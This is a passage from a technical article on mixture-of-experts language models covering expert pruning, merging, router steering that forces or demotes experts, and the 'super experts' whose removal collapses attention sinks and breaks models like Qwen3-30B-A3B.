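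Ali and colleagues also tried three ways to get more out of the remaining experts. They sent each removed expert's tokens to the most similar expert in the layer, adjusted another expert's output to match the missing one, and added a share of the deleted parameters to the remaining experts. None of these beat ordinary refill with the right weights on any of the models. They had to rebuild the techniques from published descriptions, so the original programs might do somewhat better. But if most experts had a near-duplicate in their layer, sending tokens to the duplicate should have worked well.

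The last two columns of the table show that scale matters. OLMoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite were trained without renormalisation, and renormalising after pruning lowered their scores by 0.8 to 8.5 points, depending on the model and how much of it was pruned. Moonlight was trained with renormalisation, and at 50% pruning it scored higher when renormalisation was kept. It seems safest to keep whichever convention the model was trained with.

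*REAP the Experts* (Lasby, Lazarevich and colleagues, 2025) splits the error of refill into substitution error, which comes from replacing one expert's output with another's, and renormalisation error, which comes from rescaling the rest. It calls substitution error dominant because renormalisation changes only the scale of the other experts' contribution, not its direction. The derivation assumes a layer whose weights add up to one before and after the removal, so it doesn't cover OLMoE or DeepSeek-V2-Lite, where removing an expert can inflate the whole sum.

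### Merging experts instead of deleting them

A blend of several experts might replace a missing one even if no single expert can. Merging combines the parameters of two or more experts into one new expert and gives it their combined weight. Earlier work found that merging preserves multiple-choice accuracy better than pruning, but Lasby and colleagues argue that it removes something the model needs to write.

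Suppose that a token uses experts i and j with weights gᵢ and gⱼ. Their joint contribution is

gᵢfᵢ + gⱼfⱼ = (gᵢ + gⱼ) [r fᵢ + (1 − r) fⱼ], where r = gᵢ / (gᵢ + gⱼ)

The router changes the ratio r from token to token, whereas a merged expert has one fixed mixture for all of them. Even with the best fixed mixture, the average squared error is roughly

E[(gᵢ + gⱼ)²] × Var(r) × E[|fᵢ − fⱼ|²]

where E is the average over tokens and Var(r) the variance of the ratio. The error disappears only if the router always mixes the two experts in the same proportion or if the experts are identical. Deleting an expert, by contrast, causes an error only for tokens that would have used it, and the router can still weight each of the others separately. The derivation simplifies a good deal. It treats the merged expert's output as a fixed blend of the two original outputs, which would be exact only for linear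 networks, and it assumes that the three factors are nearly unrelated.

Lasby and colleagues halved the number of experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B using several methods. REAP, their pruning method, deletes the experts with the smallest average weighted output on the tokens that use them. The pruned model scored 54.1% on code, against 55.8% for the original, while two merging methods reached 36.4% and 39.7%. On multiple-choice questions, the better merging method scored 54.2% and REAP 50.3%, both far below the original model's 72.1%. The merged models also produced less varied text than the pruned model, and their next-token probabilities drifted away from the original model's more quickly as a reply grew longer.

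Creative writing is an exception to the pattern. One merged version of the same model scored only 0.8%, but the other scored 72.5%, slightly above the pruned model's 71.8%. Merging is therefore unreliable, but not always bad. The formula applies to both merging methods, so it doesn't explain why their scores differed so much.

Lasby and colleagues also compared the average output of each expert within the layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B. These outputs were fairly close together in the early layers and more spread out in the late layers, where merging shrank the spread by a factor of up to 100. Averaging experts could therefore do the most damage in the late layers.

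### Are the experts redundant or specialized?

Experts in the same layer seem to be poor copies of one another, yet pruning can delete half of them and leave a model that still writes good code. These findings are compatible because an expert can be dispensable either when another expert does the same work or when the task doesn't need that work.

The second explanation has strong support. When Jha removed half the experts from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, using mostly code to choose them, perplexity rose by 2.1% on code and by 131% on general conversation. When Lasby and colleagues instead chose experts using ordinary web text, accuracy on code collapsed, and some of the compressed models no longer produced coherent output and scored 0%. Ali and colleagues used school mathematics problems to choose which half of OLMoE's experts to remove, and the model kept 97% of its accuracy on new problems of that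 kind, with plain refill and no fitted substitutes. In each successful case, the model could do without half its experts only on the kind of task used to choose them.

A coding model seems to need more than coding specialists. Jha tried keeping the experts with the highest ratio of importance for code to importance for general text. The score separated the specialists from the rest, but the resulting models wrote worse code than those that kept the experts with the largest contributions overall. The more weight Jha gave to the ratio, the worse the results. Some of the experts that matter most for code evidently matter for general text too, and selecting for specialists removes them.

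The router's scores can make experts look more interchangeable than they are. Kapusuzoglu, Pryor and colleagues (2026), in *When Load-Balancing Goes Too Far*, measure how evenly a router spreads its probabilities for a token by their entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

A router choosing among N experts has a maximum entropy of log₂ N, reached when it gives them all the same probability. Average entropy was 74.3% of the maximum in Mixtral and 90.8% in gpt-oss-20b. The researchers call gpt-oss-20b's pattern over-dispersed routing and attribute it to an unusually strong load-balancing penalty in training. However, they compared finished models and did not train any with different penalties, so the cause remains uncertain.

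The experts in gpt-oss-20b clearly differ in what they contribute, even though the router spreads its probabilities almost evenly among them. When Kapusuzoglu and colleagues randomly deleted 8 of the 32 experts in every layer, perplexity on Wikipedia text improved from 126 to 41, but accuracy on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, fell from 76.7% to 33.3%. Deleting the same number of experts chosen by REAP lowered mathematics accuracy only to 73.3%, but reduced accuracy on graduate-level science questions from 64.5% to 47.7%. With a method designed to protect the worst-affected subject, science accuracy was 65.5% and mathematics accuracy fell to 63.3%. In Mixtral, where the router's probabilities were more concentrated, random deletion worsened both perplexity and accuracy.

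The improvement in perplexity is less impressive than it looks, because the intact gpt-oss-20b handles this kind of text badly. Its perplexity on the test text was 126, against Mixtral's 4.8, so it had a lot of room to improve. Kapusuzoglu and colleagues also compared only five versions of the model, too few for a statistically significant relation between perplexity and accuracy. But the result for random deletion doesn't depend on that relation.

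The choice of experts to remove can matter just as much in much larger models. Lasby and colleagues compared two ways of choosing half the experts to remove from Qwen3-Coder-480B. Its code score fell from 63.6% to 1.0% when they removed the least frequently used experts, but only to 61.9% when they chose with REAP. Experts that process few tokens can evidently be indispensable for those tokens.

It is harder to establish what the experts specialize in. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026) argue in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* that similar vectors must get similar scores, because a router multiplies each token's vector by a fixed matrix. They confirmed this in five models, and also found that texts from different collections tend to use different experts because their vectors differ. But dissimilar vectors can get similar scores too, so two texts that use the same expert don't necessarily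 have anything in common.

The patterns also don't follow subject matter at a finer scale. Wang and colleagues ran solutions to 30 competition problems, written by 60 language models, through three MoE models. For each solution, they listed the experts that handled most of the tokens. Different models' solutions to the same problem shared only about 60% of these experts, roughly the same share as one model's solutions to different problems. The "myth" in the title is the idea that experts have specialties a person could name. Wang and colleagues still regard specialisation as necessary and don't claim that the experts are interchangeable, because a model whose experts all did the same work would be wasting its parameters.

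Overall, the evidence that experts are distinct is stronger than the evidence that they are duplicates. When one is removed, the others seldom perform the same computation. More often, the layer still works because the missing contribution was small, because the other experts' combined output happened to compensate for it, or because the current text didn't require it, which can change as the model generates more text.

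### Reading a prompt and writing a reply

An expert that seems useless while a model reads a prompt may be important once the model starts to write. For example, Wang and colleagues gave gpt-oss-20b a difficult exam question and, separately, an encyclopedia passage about Wimbledon. In the late layers, the model used almost exactly the same experts to read both. As it answered the exam question, its choice of experts moved further and further from that shared pattern.

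They then tested whether the idle experts mattered. Using a single handwritten paragraph as a guide, they kept the 12 most-used of the 32 experts in the last layers and removed the other 20. They measured log perplexity, the average negative log-probability of the tokens, on various texts. With the last two layers pruned, log perplexity rose by less than 10% on prompts about four different topics. It rose substantially once the text included a reply, whether gpt-oss-20b had written the reply or it came from elsewhere.

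Wang and colleagues suggest that the late layers mostly prepare the next output. Replies from gpt-oss-20b begin with nearly identical reasoning, such as "We need to", whatever the request. The late layers may therefore be in much the same state while the model processes any prompt, which would explain why the router selects the same experts each time. Consistent with this explanation, the overlap in selected experts shrank when they left out the special formatting that marks a conversation, and they saw no comparable effect in ERNIE-4.5, which doesn't reason at length before it answers.

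The difference between reading and writing can also be reversed. In OLMoE, Kapusuzoglu and colleagues found that routing distinguished sharply between subjects while the model read, but much less while it wrote. The two phases can use the experts differently, but the experts a prompt leaves idle are not always the ones the reply will need. Which phase shows sharper differences between subjects depends on the model.

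The pruning experiment shows how someone could remove 20 of 32 experts from a layer of gpt-oss-20b, see almost no harm when checking the model on a set of prompts, and still have damaged the part of the model that writes the answer. It doesn't show that the altered model would have produced gibberish, because it only measured how well the model predicted existing replies.

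## What happens when router scores are forced up or down?

Forcing an expert into use affects every token, while removing one affects only the tokens that would have used it. The steering rule that Fayyaz and colleagues used to make models follow a supplied document can both remove experts and force them into use.

### The steering rule

For each token, the program converts the router scores z of a layer into log-probabilities:

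s = log softmax(z)

These are negative numbers, typically between −15 and 0. Let sₘₐₓ be the highest and sₘᵢₙ the lowest in the layer. The program then overwrites the scores of the chosen experts:

promoted expert: s = sₘₐₓ + ε

demoted expert: s = sₘᵢₙ − ε

Here ε is a small margin such as 0.01. All other scores stay the same. The program applies softmax again, and the layer selects its top k experts and renormalises their weights as usual.

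Raw scores have different ranges in different models, so Fayyaz and colleagues take the logarithm to give the margin a consistent effect. With a softmax router, this step doesn't change the result, because it subtracts the same number from every score in the layer and softmax depends only on the gaps between scores.

### Demoting an expert is masking with refill

A demoted expert ranks last in its layer, so it never runs as long as at least k other experts remain. The next-ranked expert takes its slot. After renormalisation, the output is the same as if the demoted expert had been masked before top-k selection, so the refill formula applies unchanged.

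*Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* (2026) uses the lowest score rather than a very large negative number, on the grounds that a very large negative number would flatten the differences between the selected experts' weights. This can't happen with an ordinary softmax followed by renormalisation, because the ratio between two experts' weights depends only on the gap between their own scores, regardless of any third expert's score.

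Demoting an expert and setting its score to minus infinity have different effects in models that don't renormalise. In Ali and colleagues' layer of four experts, with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, demoting the first expert lowers its probability to just under that of the last. The second and third experts then get weights of about 0.43 and 0.29, a total of 0.72. With a score of minus infinity for the first expert, the total would be 0.83. In a layer with 64 or 128 experts, the lowest probability is usually close to zero, so the two methods give almost the same weights.

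For Qwen3, the faithfulness setting of Fayyaz and colleagues consists entirely of demotion: the program blocks 500 experts and forces none.

### Forcing an expert takes weight from the others

Suppose a layer runs two experts per token and rescales their probabilities to sum to 1. If the router gives three of the experts probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.01, the first two normally run, with weights of 0.625 and 0.375.

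Forcing the third expert raises its score to just above the favorite's, so the runner-up loses its slot. The forced expert gets a weight of 0.5025 and the favorite gets 0.4975. An expert that the router had scored as almost irrelevant now accounts for about half of the layer's weighted sum. The same happens for every token, including tokens that the router would never have sent to that expert.

The rule gives the forced expert almost the same score as the token's top-scoring expert. When the model uses two experts per token, these two therefore split the weight about 50–50, whatever the top-scoring expert's original probability. If the forced expert already had the highest score, the rule changes almost nothing.

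With more slots, a single forced expert gets between 1/k and about half of the weight. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the top expert typically has a weight of 0.42 and each of the other selected experts has 0.08. Forcing in an unselected expert gives it and the top expert about 0.31 each, and the other six share the remaining 0.37.

That may not be enough to push the text in the forced expert's direction. In the experiment on religious words by Athmaram and colleagues, the model rescaled the nominal weights of 0.42 and 0.125. The religion expert actually received about 0.55 in the condition that made religious words more likely and 0.27 in the condition that had no measurable effect. A forced expert can therefore displace much of the layer's normal computation without contributing anything recognizable.

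### When the router has no choice left

All experts forced in the same layer get the same score. The table shows the share of the weight that goes to forced experts, assuming the router would have selected none of them and the weights in Qwen3-30B-A3B are typical.

| Forced experts in the layer | Mixtral (2 run per token) | Qwen3-30B-A3B (8 run per token) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 31% |
| 2 | 100% | 50% |
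| 4 | not possible | 72% |
| 8 | not possible | 100% |

Once the number of forced experts reaches k, the layer's output is

y = (1/k) Σ Eᵢ(h), over the k forced experts

The router scores no longer appear in the formula. The output still varies from token to token because h does, but the same k experts process every token with equal weights. In effect, the layer becomes a small dense layer made of experts that were never combined this way in training.

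If more than k experts are forced up, their scores tie, and the program's tie-breaking rule determines which of them run. Bandarkar, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts*, add a tiny random number to each forced score to break such ties. Wang, Fayyaz and Peng (2026), in *Routes of Reasoning*, force at most k experts per layer. This limit avoids ties, but the forced experts can still be the only ones that run in a layer.

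This can easily happen in Mixtral, where two forced experts in the same layer are enough. Fayyaz and colleagues forced 10 of Mixtral's 256 experts for faithfulness. If 10 experts were picked at random from the 32 layers, there would be about a 75% chance that at least two shared a layer. The experts most strongly linked to faithfulness cluster in the middle layers, which makes sharing a layer more likely.

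### Forcing without renormalisation

In a model that doesn't renormalise, forcing also changes the total weight. In the two-slot example, the forced expert's raised score enlarges the sum that softmax divides by. The two selected experts get weights of about 0.34 and 0.33, so their total falls from 0.80 to 0.67. If both slots go to forced experts that previously had almost no probability, each gets about 0.25. The router then no longer affects which experts run, but its highest probability still determines how large the layer's output is.

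Adding a fixed bonus to some experts' router scores can raise the total weight of the selected experts. Athmaram and colleagues added eight points to the scores of chosen experts in OLMoE, and the total rose from about 0.4 to about 0.98. They were trying to make the model write digits after a colon, but digits stayed at about 4% of the output. When they repeated the experiment with the weights scaled back to their usual total, the share of digits rose to 28%.

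They also measured how likely the steered text was under the unaltered OLMoE. The average negative log-probability per token was 8.6 with the inflated weights, 5.9 with the usual total and 0.8 for normal output. Some increase is expected, since digits are unlikely where a type name belongs. But both steered versions used the same experts, so the difference between 8.6 and 5.9 comes from the size of the layer's output. Even with the usual total, the text was far from normal, and only 4 of the 40 outputs began with a valid time.

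### Why forcing harms fluency sooner than demoting

Fayyaz and colleagues plotted Qwen3's fluency against the number of experts they changed. Fluency fell at a much lower number when they forced experts than when they demoted them. In line with this, their faithfulness settings for every model demote far more experts than they force.

| Model | Experts in all | Run per token in each layer | Forced | Demoted |
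|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 4,608 | 4 | 5 | 100 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 768 | 4 | 10 | 50 |
| Mixtral | 256 | 2 | 10 | 100 |
| OLMoE | 1,024 | 8 | 0 | 50 |
| Phi-3.5-MoE (Microsoft) | 512 | 2 | 10 | 75 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 6,144 | 8 | 0 | 500 |

They give two main explanations. Only a few experts run for each token, so forcing one in takes up one of those few slots, while demoting one leaves the router many alternatives. They also argue that load balancing during training prepares a model to fall back on similar experts when one is missing.

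The arithmetic supports the first explanation. If the router spreads weight evenly across experts over many tokens, each expert in Qwen3-30B-A3B has 1/128 of the weight in its layer. Averaged over all tokens, demoting one expert redistributes less than 1% of that weight, while forcing one redistributes about 30%. By this rough measure, forcing one expert has about the same effect as demoting 40, and demoting 500 is comparable to forcing 13.

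A plot against the number of experts therefore compares interventions of very different sizes. Forcing 96 experts in Qwen3, two in each layer, assigns about half of the weight in every layer to fixed experts, while demoting 96 average experts redistributes only 1.6% of the weight. To find out whether forcing is worse in itself, researchers would have to compare the two at equal amounts of redistributed weight.

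The gap should also be much smaller in Mixtral, where an average expert has an eighth of its layer's weight and forcing one expert shifts only about as much weight as demoting three. The plot covers only Qwen3, so it can't confirm this. Fayyaz and colleagues forced 10 experts in Mixtral and none in Qwen3, which fits the prediction. But this is weak evidence, because they chose those numbers for their effect on faithfulness as well as for their side effects.

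The second explanation is much less convincing. Load balancing rewards an even spread of tokens, which doesn't require experts to learn the same thing. Bandarkar and colleagues also say that it introduces some redundancy, but they didn't test this. Fayyaz and colleagues themselves cite earlier findings that point the other way. OLMoE's developers found little overlap between experts that run for the same token, and the Qwen Team says its form of load balancing makes experts more diverse. Song and Zheng's measurements, in which the next-ranked expert supplied almost none of the missing output, also count against the idea that training makes experts substitutes for one another.

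Demotion can also do serious harm, which suggests that many experts lack a good substitute. Bandarkar and colleagues found that demoting experts that specialize in languages other than English did little damage in the middle layers but caused a large drop in performance in other layers. Wang and colleagues used the steering rule to stop models from repeatedly checking finished answers. Demoting experts linked to planning shortened the output by a median of 30.4% across four models and four tests, and accuracy never fell by more than 0.5 points. When they demoted the same number of randomly chosen experts, output became longer in 14 of 16 cases and accuracy often fell.

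Demoting 100 of the experts that Wang and colleagues linked to carrying out calculations, or 1.6% of all experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B, reduced the model's accuracy on 100 mathematics problems to 40%. On one problem, the model repeated a fragment of a multiplication until it reached the limit of 16,384 tokens. With only 30 of these experts demoted, it had solved the same problem, though in 64 sentences instead of 31. Fayyaz and colleagues demoted five times as many experts in the same model without such a breakdown, so the choice of experts matters more than their number.

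Athmaram and colleagues removed a single expert that the router had selected for a religious word or a clock time, and found no reliably greater loss than when they removed another expert from the same layer. This doesn't establish that other experts can substitute for the missing one, because both removals could have done some harm. For clock times, the model was also 99.98% certain of the right kind of token before the removal, which left little room for a measurable drop.

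Demotion usually has a mild effect because it changes little of the layer's output on average, and the router can still choose different experts for different tokens. Load balancing may also help somewhat, but no experiment here compares models trained with and without it.

### Is the rule "soft"?

Fayyaz and colleagues call their method soft because it changes scores by a minimal amount and keeps several experts involved. It is soft in one respect, since a single forced expert never gets much more than half of the weight unless the router already favored it that strongly. Athmaram and colleagues' eight-point bonus gave the forced expert about 96%. The extra weight affects the output even when the expert already ranks first. A bonus of six points already put the chosen expert first in every steered layer, but raising it to eight increased the probability of a clock time from 14% to 46%.

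The word is misleading in other respects. The margin of 0.01 is added to the highest score, not to the forced expert's own score, so the forced expert's score can change by much more than 0.01. If that expert starts at −10 and the top-scoring expert has a probability of 0.5, the rule raises the forced expert's score by 9.3 points and multiplies its probability before the final softmax by about 11,000. A demoted expert contributes nothing. When forced experts fill all the slots, the router's own scores have no effect.

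Bandarkar and colleagues call the same rule a "hard" intervention. Their own soft version adds half a standard deviation of the layer's scores to the chosen expert's score, which makes the expert more likely to run but doesn't guarantee it.

### What happened in other studies that amplified experts

Forcing doesn't always damage the text. Bandarkar and colleagues identified experts that a model uses for mathematics in English, then promoted them while it solved problems in ten other languages. In gpt-oss-20b, forcing nine experts with the hard rule raised average accuracy from 68.9% to 71.5%. An expert chosen this way could have been active on as few as 35% of the English mathematics tokens, but forcing made it run on every token. The model had to write out its answers, so its text must have remained largely coherent.

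These gains came only from intervening on a few experts in the middle layers. Extending the intervention slightly beyond those layers reduced accuracy, and even in the successful settings Phi-3.5-MoE lost 2.4 points on English mathematics. Phi-3.5-MoE performed best with the smallest interventions. Bandarkar and colleagues point out that each change has much more impact in this model because it runs only two experts per token.

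*Two Experts Are All You Need for Steering Thinking* reports the clearest collapse under amplification. Its method, RICE, multiplies the weights of its chosen experts only when the router selects them, and its formula doesn't rescale the weights afterwards. If an expert has an eighth of the layer's usual total weight, a multiplier of 64 raises its weight to eight times that total, and a multiplier of 512 raises it to 64 times.

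The table shows the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1 on 30 competition problems. Without RICE, it was 73.3%.

| Multiplier | Two chosen experts | Five chosen experts | Two random experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 83.3% | 76.7% | 73.3% |
| 64 | 83.3% | 50.0% | 66.7% |
| 128 | 83.3% | 13.3% | 63.3% |
| 256 | 60.0% | 0.0% | 73.3% |
| 512 | 46.7% | 0.0% | 63.3% |

When the amplification was too strong, the model repeated meaningless tokens. Each problem is worth 3.3 points, so the best improvement equals three problems, and the researchers chose the multiplier on these same problems. The fall to zero is far too large to be chance. Bad expert selection in the amplified layers alone can't explain it either, because the router still chooses the experts there.

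## Why can removing three experts out of six thousand break a model?

Three of the 6,144 experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B, which Su and colleagues call super experts, have their most important effect on the first token of a text. Every later token attends to the first, so damage to that token affects the whole reply. The formulas for removing an expert understate this effect because they describe only one token in one layer.

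### From one expert to an attention sink

An attention layer contains many heads that run in parallel. Each head compares the current token's query vector with the key vectors of that token and all earlier ones, turns the results into weights with softmax, and adds up the tokens' value vectors using those weights. The weights must add up to one, even when no token is relevant. In many trained models, much of the weight then goes to the first token, whose value vector is small, so the head adds little to the residual stream. A token that draws attention in this way, regardless of its meaning, is called an attention sink.

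In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the sink forms over three layers. In layer 1 (the second, since numbering starts at 0), the router gives expert 68 an exceptionally high score for the first token. The expert's output has an extreme value in one of its 2,048 entries, and the layer adds this output to the residual stream. Expert 92 in layer 2 and expert 82 in layer 3 enlarge the same entry. The result is a massive activation, a value orders of magnitude larger than ordinary ones, that stays in the residual stream through nearly all the remaining layers.

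Research on dense models suggests how a feed-forward network can produce such a large value for one token and not for others. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, found that in Llama 2 7B the extreme entries are approximately

output ≈ λ(s · h)²

where h is the token's rescaled vector, s a fixed direction and λ a very large number. Because of the square, a token that lines up with s ten times less closely gets an output a hundred times smaller. Experts have the same internal structure as these networks, so the explanation probably carries over. In the dense models, a late layer adds an equally large value of the opposite sign, which removes the massive activation before the model makes its prediction.

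The massive activation changes the input to attention. Before each attention layer, the model divides a token's vector by its length and multiplies it by the square root of the number of entries. Suppose one of the 2,048 entries is 744 and the others are about 1. Rescaling changes these values to about 45 and 0.06. Most of what distinguished this token from others is now negligible, so attention receives nearly the same vector whatever the text begins with. The model can learn to give this vector a key that other tokens' queries match and a value that adds little. Su and colleagues observed both properties in Llama-2-7B.

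Suppose a head puts 90% of its weight on the sink and 10% on all other tokens. If the sink's weight falls by nine tenths, to 9%, the other tokens receive 91%. Their contribution becomes about nine times as large, provided they divide the weight in the same proportions as before. A head that used to add almost nothing now adds a strong mixture of other tokens' values at every position.

### Which experts qualify

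To find super experts, Su and colleagues run text through a model and record the largest absolute value a that each expert produces. An expert qualifies if it meets three conditions:

- a is above the 99.5th percentile of all experts' values.
- a is more than a tenth of the highest value.
- The expert is in a layer where massive activations form.

| Model | Experts counted | Super experts | Location |
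|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 6,144 | 3 | Layers 1, 2 and 3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 15,677 | 10 | Seven layers between 8 and 35 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 1,782 | 2 | Layers 3 and 4 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 256 | 1 | Layer 1 |

The boundary is clear in Qwen3, where the three super experts reached 744, 540 and 430 and the next expert only 63.5. Su and colleagues found the same three in four releases of the model, from the base version to those later trained for conversation and reasoning. The three also stayed the same across English and Chinese text, mathematics, code, legal documents and medical dialogues. Moderate changes to the thresholds made no difference in Qwen3, DeepSeek-V2-Lite or Mixtral.

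DeepSeek-R1 is less clear-cut. Its tenth-largest value is 67.0, just above the threshold of 61.6. Five of its ten super experts are shared experts, so masking or steering the router can't switch them off.

The third condition excludes experts in the last layers that also produce extreme values. When Su and colleagues removed three of these from Qwen3's final layer, perplexity went from 8.70 to 8.71, and the model's answers did not become repetitive. By the final layer, the massive activation has already had its effect in the attention layers.

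### What happens without them

Su and colleagues skipped the super experts whenever the router selected them. As a control, they removed the same number of experts at random, either from the whole model or from the layers that contain the super experts. The table gives results for the intact model, the model without super experts, and the model with experts removed at random from any layer. The mathematics test is GSM8K for the first three rows and the harder Math-500 for the two reasoning models.

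| Model | Average accuracy (%) | Mathematics (%) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, reasoning off | 70.2 / 55.0 / 70.4 | 89.6 / 42.4 / 89.8 | 8.70 / 59.86 / 8.71 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 60.3 / 43.9 / 60.3 | 37.8 / 9.8 / 37.4 | 6.31 / 10.75 / 6.31 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 67.8 / 49.4 / 67.8 | 57.3 / 24.3 / 58.2 | 3.84 / 6.23 / 3.86 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, reasoning on | 69.4 / 4.0 / 69.3 | 88.0 / 1.4 / 89.0 | 8.70 / 59.86 / 8.71 |
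| DeepSeek-R1 | 75.6 / 1.8 / 75.5 | 97.6 / 4.0 / 98.0 | 3.33 / 5.18 / 3.35 |

Removing other experts from the same early layers was as harmless as removing them from anywhere in the model, so the damage doesn't come from disturbing the early layers in general.

With reasoning off, Qwen3 still solved 42% of the school mathematics problems, so its text can't have been pure gibberish. With reasoning on, it solved almost nothing. The two modes were given different tests, which accounts for part of the gap, but long reasoning also gives a damaged model many more chances to go wrong. On Math-500, nearly every answer from the reasoning models repeated itself until it reached the length limit. In the published examples, DeepSeek-R1 eventually writes "the" over and over, while Qwen3 keeps restating the problem in grammatical English.

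The models also did poorly on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions with four options each. Qwen3 scored 18.7% and DeepSeek-R1 scored 5.1%. Random guessing would score about 25%, so many of the replies must have contained no usable answer.

Despite this collapse, DeepSeek-R1's perplexity rose only from 3.33 to 5.18, a smaller increase than in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, which kept most of its average accuracy. Perplexity is measured on existing text, so the model never has to continue from its own mistakes. The random control is weaker for DeepSeek-R1 than for the other models because five of the removed super experts process every token, while ten experts picked at random would nearly always be routed ones, which process only some tokens.

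Changing only three weights can have a similar effect. Su and colleagues traced each super expert in Qwen3 to a single weight, and all three weights feed entry 940 of the residual stream. With these weights set to zero, the model began solving a simple equation and then repeated "Wait, no, that's not" indefinitely.

### Replications

Aleksandrov, Bashirov and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism*, found the same three experts in Qwen3 and tested them on labeling online comments, a task that requires written output. When they disabled only these three, the original model's score fell to that of a program that never assigns a label.

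They also masked the least-used half or three quarters of the experts in every layer, in the original model and in versions adapted to the task with rewritten instructions or trained vectors. Every answer became unreadable whenever the mask covered all three super experts. In one adapted version, sparing the super experts while still masking half of all experts cut the share of unreadable answers from 100% to zero, and the score recovered to 0.768, compared with 0.805 before pruning.

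Losing two of the three has less predictable effects. The original Qwen3 lost half of its experts, including 68 and 92, and every answer stayed readable. An adapted version gave no readable answers without the same two super experts, but did give readable answers when Aleksandrov and colleagues kept them.

Ali and colleagues confirmed the two super experts in DeepSeek-V2-Lite. With refill, average accuracy on nine multiple-choice tests was 58.0% without the two super experts and 66.8% without two other experts from the same layers, so refill doesn't repair the damage. That 8.9-point difference is larger than the 6.0 points lost by removing half of all the model's experts with a good selection method.

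### Is the lost sink the cause?

After removing the super experts from Qwen3, Su and colleagues measured how much attention the first token had lost:

decay = 1 − average over heads of (attention on the first token after removal / attention before)

The decay was around 90% or more across the layers. It was measured only in Qwen3, so the evidence for the full chain from expert to sink is weaker in the other models.

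Aleksandrov and colleagues tested the chain more directly by keeping expert 68 and deleting only the single extreme entry in its output on the first three tokens. From layer 3 on, the sink lost two thirds of its attention, while a random change of the same size shifted much less attention. This ties the sink to the massive activation rather than to anything else the expert computes.

One of their adapted versions of Qwen3 uses trained vectors in every attention layer. Its super experts no longer produce large values, and it has neither a massive activation nor a sink. Disabling the super experts lowered its score only from 0.807 to 0.803, so they are apparently critical only when the model relies on the massive activation and sink they create. However, this version is specialized, with a perplexity of 275 on Wikipedia text, against about 7 for the original, so it doesn't show that Qwen3 could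 work without a sink in general use.

Sun and colleagues object to treating the expert, the massive activation and the sink as a single mechanism. In their training experiments, they could suppress either massive activations or sinks without making the model worse at predicting text. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) also describes a training method that suppresses massive activations but leaves sinks in place. Language models therefore don't need this mechanism in principle. But a model that learned from the start to work without a sink differs from one that loses its sink after training. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that completely removing sinks consistently reduced performance, while moderately weakening them improved it.

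Su and colleagues offer a second explanation for the endless answers: the model can no longer recognize where a text should end. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a network's activity into simpler features, on the dense model Llama-3.2-1B. The features most tied to the model's critical weights responded strongly to the token that marks the end of a text.

The evidence from Qwen3 itself points the other way. Wesel (2025), in *Language models are getting harder to kill*, set one weight to zero in each of the same three super experts. At ordinary sampling settings, the end token became more likely and the model often ended its reply immediately. To get longer replies, Wesel raised the temperature to 2.0, which makes unlikely tokens much more common. The model then wrote strings of asterisks, digits and fragments, though the high temperature may have caused some of this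 gibberish. When Aleksandrov and colleagues masked three quarters of the original Qwen3's experts, including all three super experts, none of its answers were readable, but 38% still ended normally. Removing super experts evidently affects when the model stops, but it can make replies too short as well as too long. The loss of the sink explains the damage better, although how it leads to a loop depends on how attention handles the model's own earlier output.

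### Models that depend on super experts less

Some mixture-of-experts models don't have super experts. Ali and colleagues found none in OLMoE or Moonlight. A version of the test adjusted for OLMoE's much smaller activations did flag one expert, but removing it lowered accuracy by only 0.2 points, well within the margin of error. Wesel likewise found that, in a small group of models, only Qwen3 stopped writing coherently after losing its candidate weights. He suggests that Qwen3's load balancing over the whole batch made its experts more specialized, but he didn't train models to test this. His explanation also wouldn't account for dense models, which have such weights but no load balancing.

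In gpt-oss-20b, two experts meet the definition but matter much less. Every attention head in this model has a learned sink, an extra score in the softmax with no corresponding token or value. A head can put weight on the sink and add nothing to the residual stream. According to *Abstention and Noise Filtering* (2026), the layers that can attend to the whole text put 34% of their attention on the learned sink, though half of these layers still put 9% to 17% on the first token.

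When Aleksandrov and colleagues disabled both of gpt-oss-20b's super experts, attention to the first token fell from 12.5% to 1.1% in the middle layers that attend to the whole text. Nearly half of the lost share went to the learned sink, whereas in Qwen3 almost all the attention that leaves the sink goes to the rest of the text. The original gpt-oss-20b's score on the labeling task did not fall, and the largest drop in any adapted version was from 0.784 to 0.726. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) suggests that gpt-oss still forms massive activations because its learned sink has no value vector and so can't add a constant to the residual stream as the first token can.

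Newer designs reduce the need for a sink in other ways:

- **Gated attention** multiplies each head's output by a learned factor between zero and one, so the head can shut itself off. *What Broke & Why* (2026), which discusses the method as part of Qwen3.5, reports that it cut attention to the first token from 46.7% to 4.8%. In the small dense model Pythia-410M, *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) found that gating reduced massive activations as well.
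- **Training penalties** discourage sinks and massive activations directly. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) gives LongCat-Flash, another mixture-of-experts model, as an example.

A learned sink doesn't always take over completely from the first token, which can still draw substantial attention in DeepSeek-V4, according to *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026). These findings describe attention in intact models. They make it plausible that the newer designs better tolerate the loss of any single expert, but confirming this would require removing experts.

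### Interventions that hit or miss the super experts

Removing three of Qwen3's experts at random has only about a 0.15% chance of removing a super expert. But pruning a random half of the experts in each layer has an 87.5% chance of removing at least one super expert and a 12.5% chance of removing all three.

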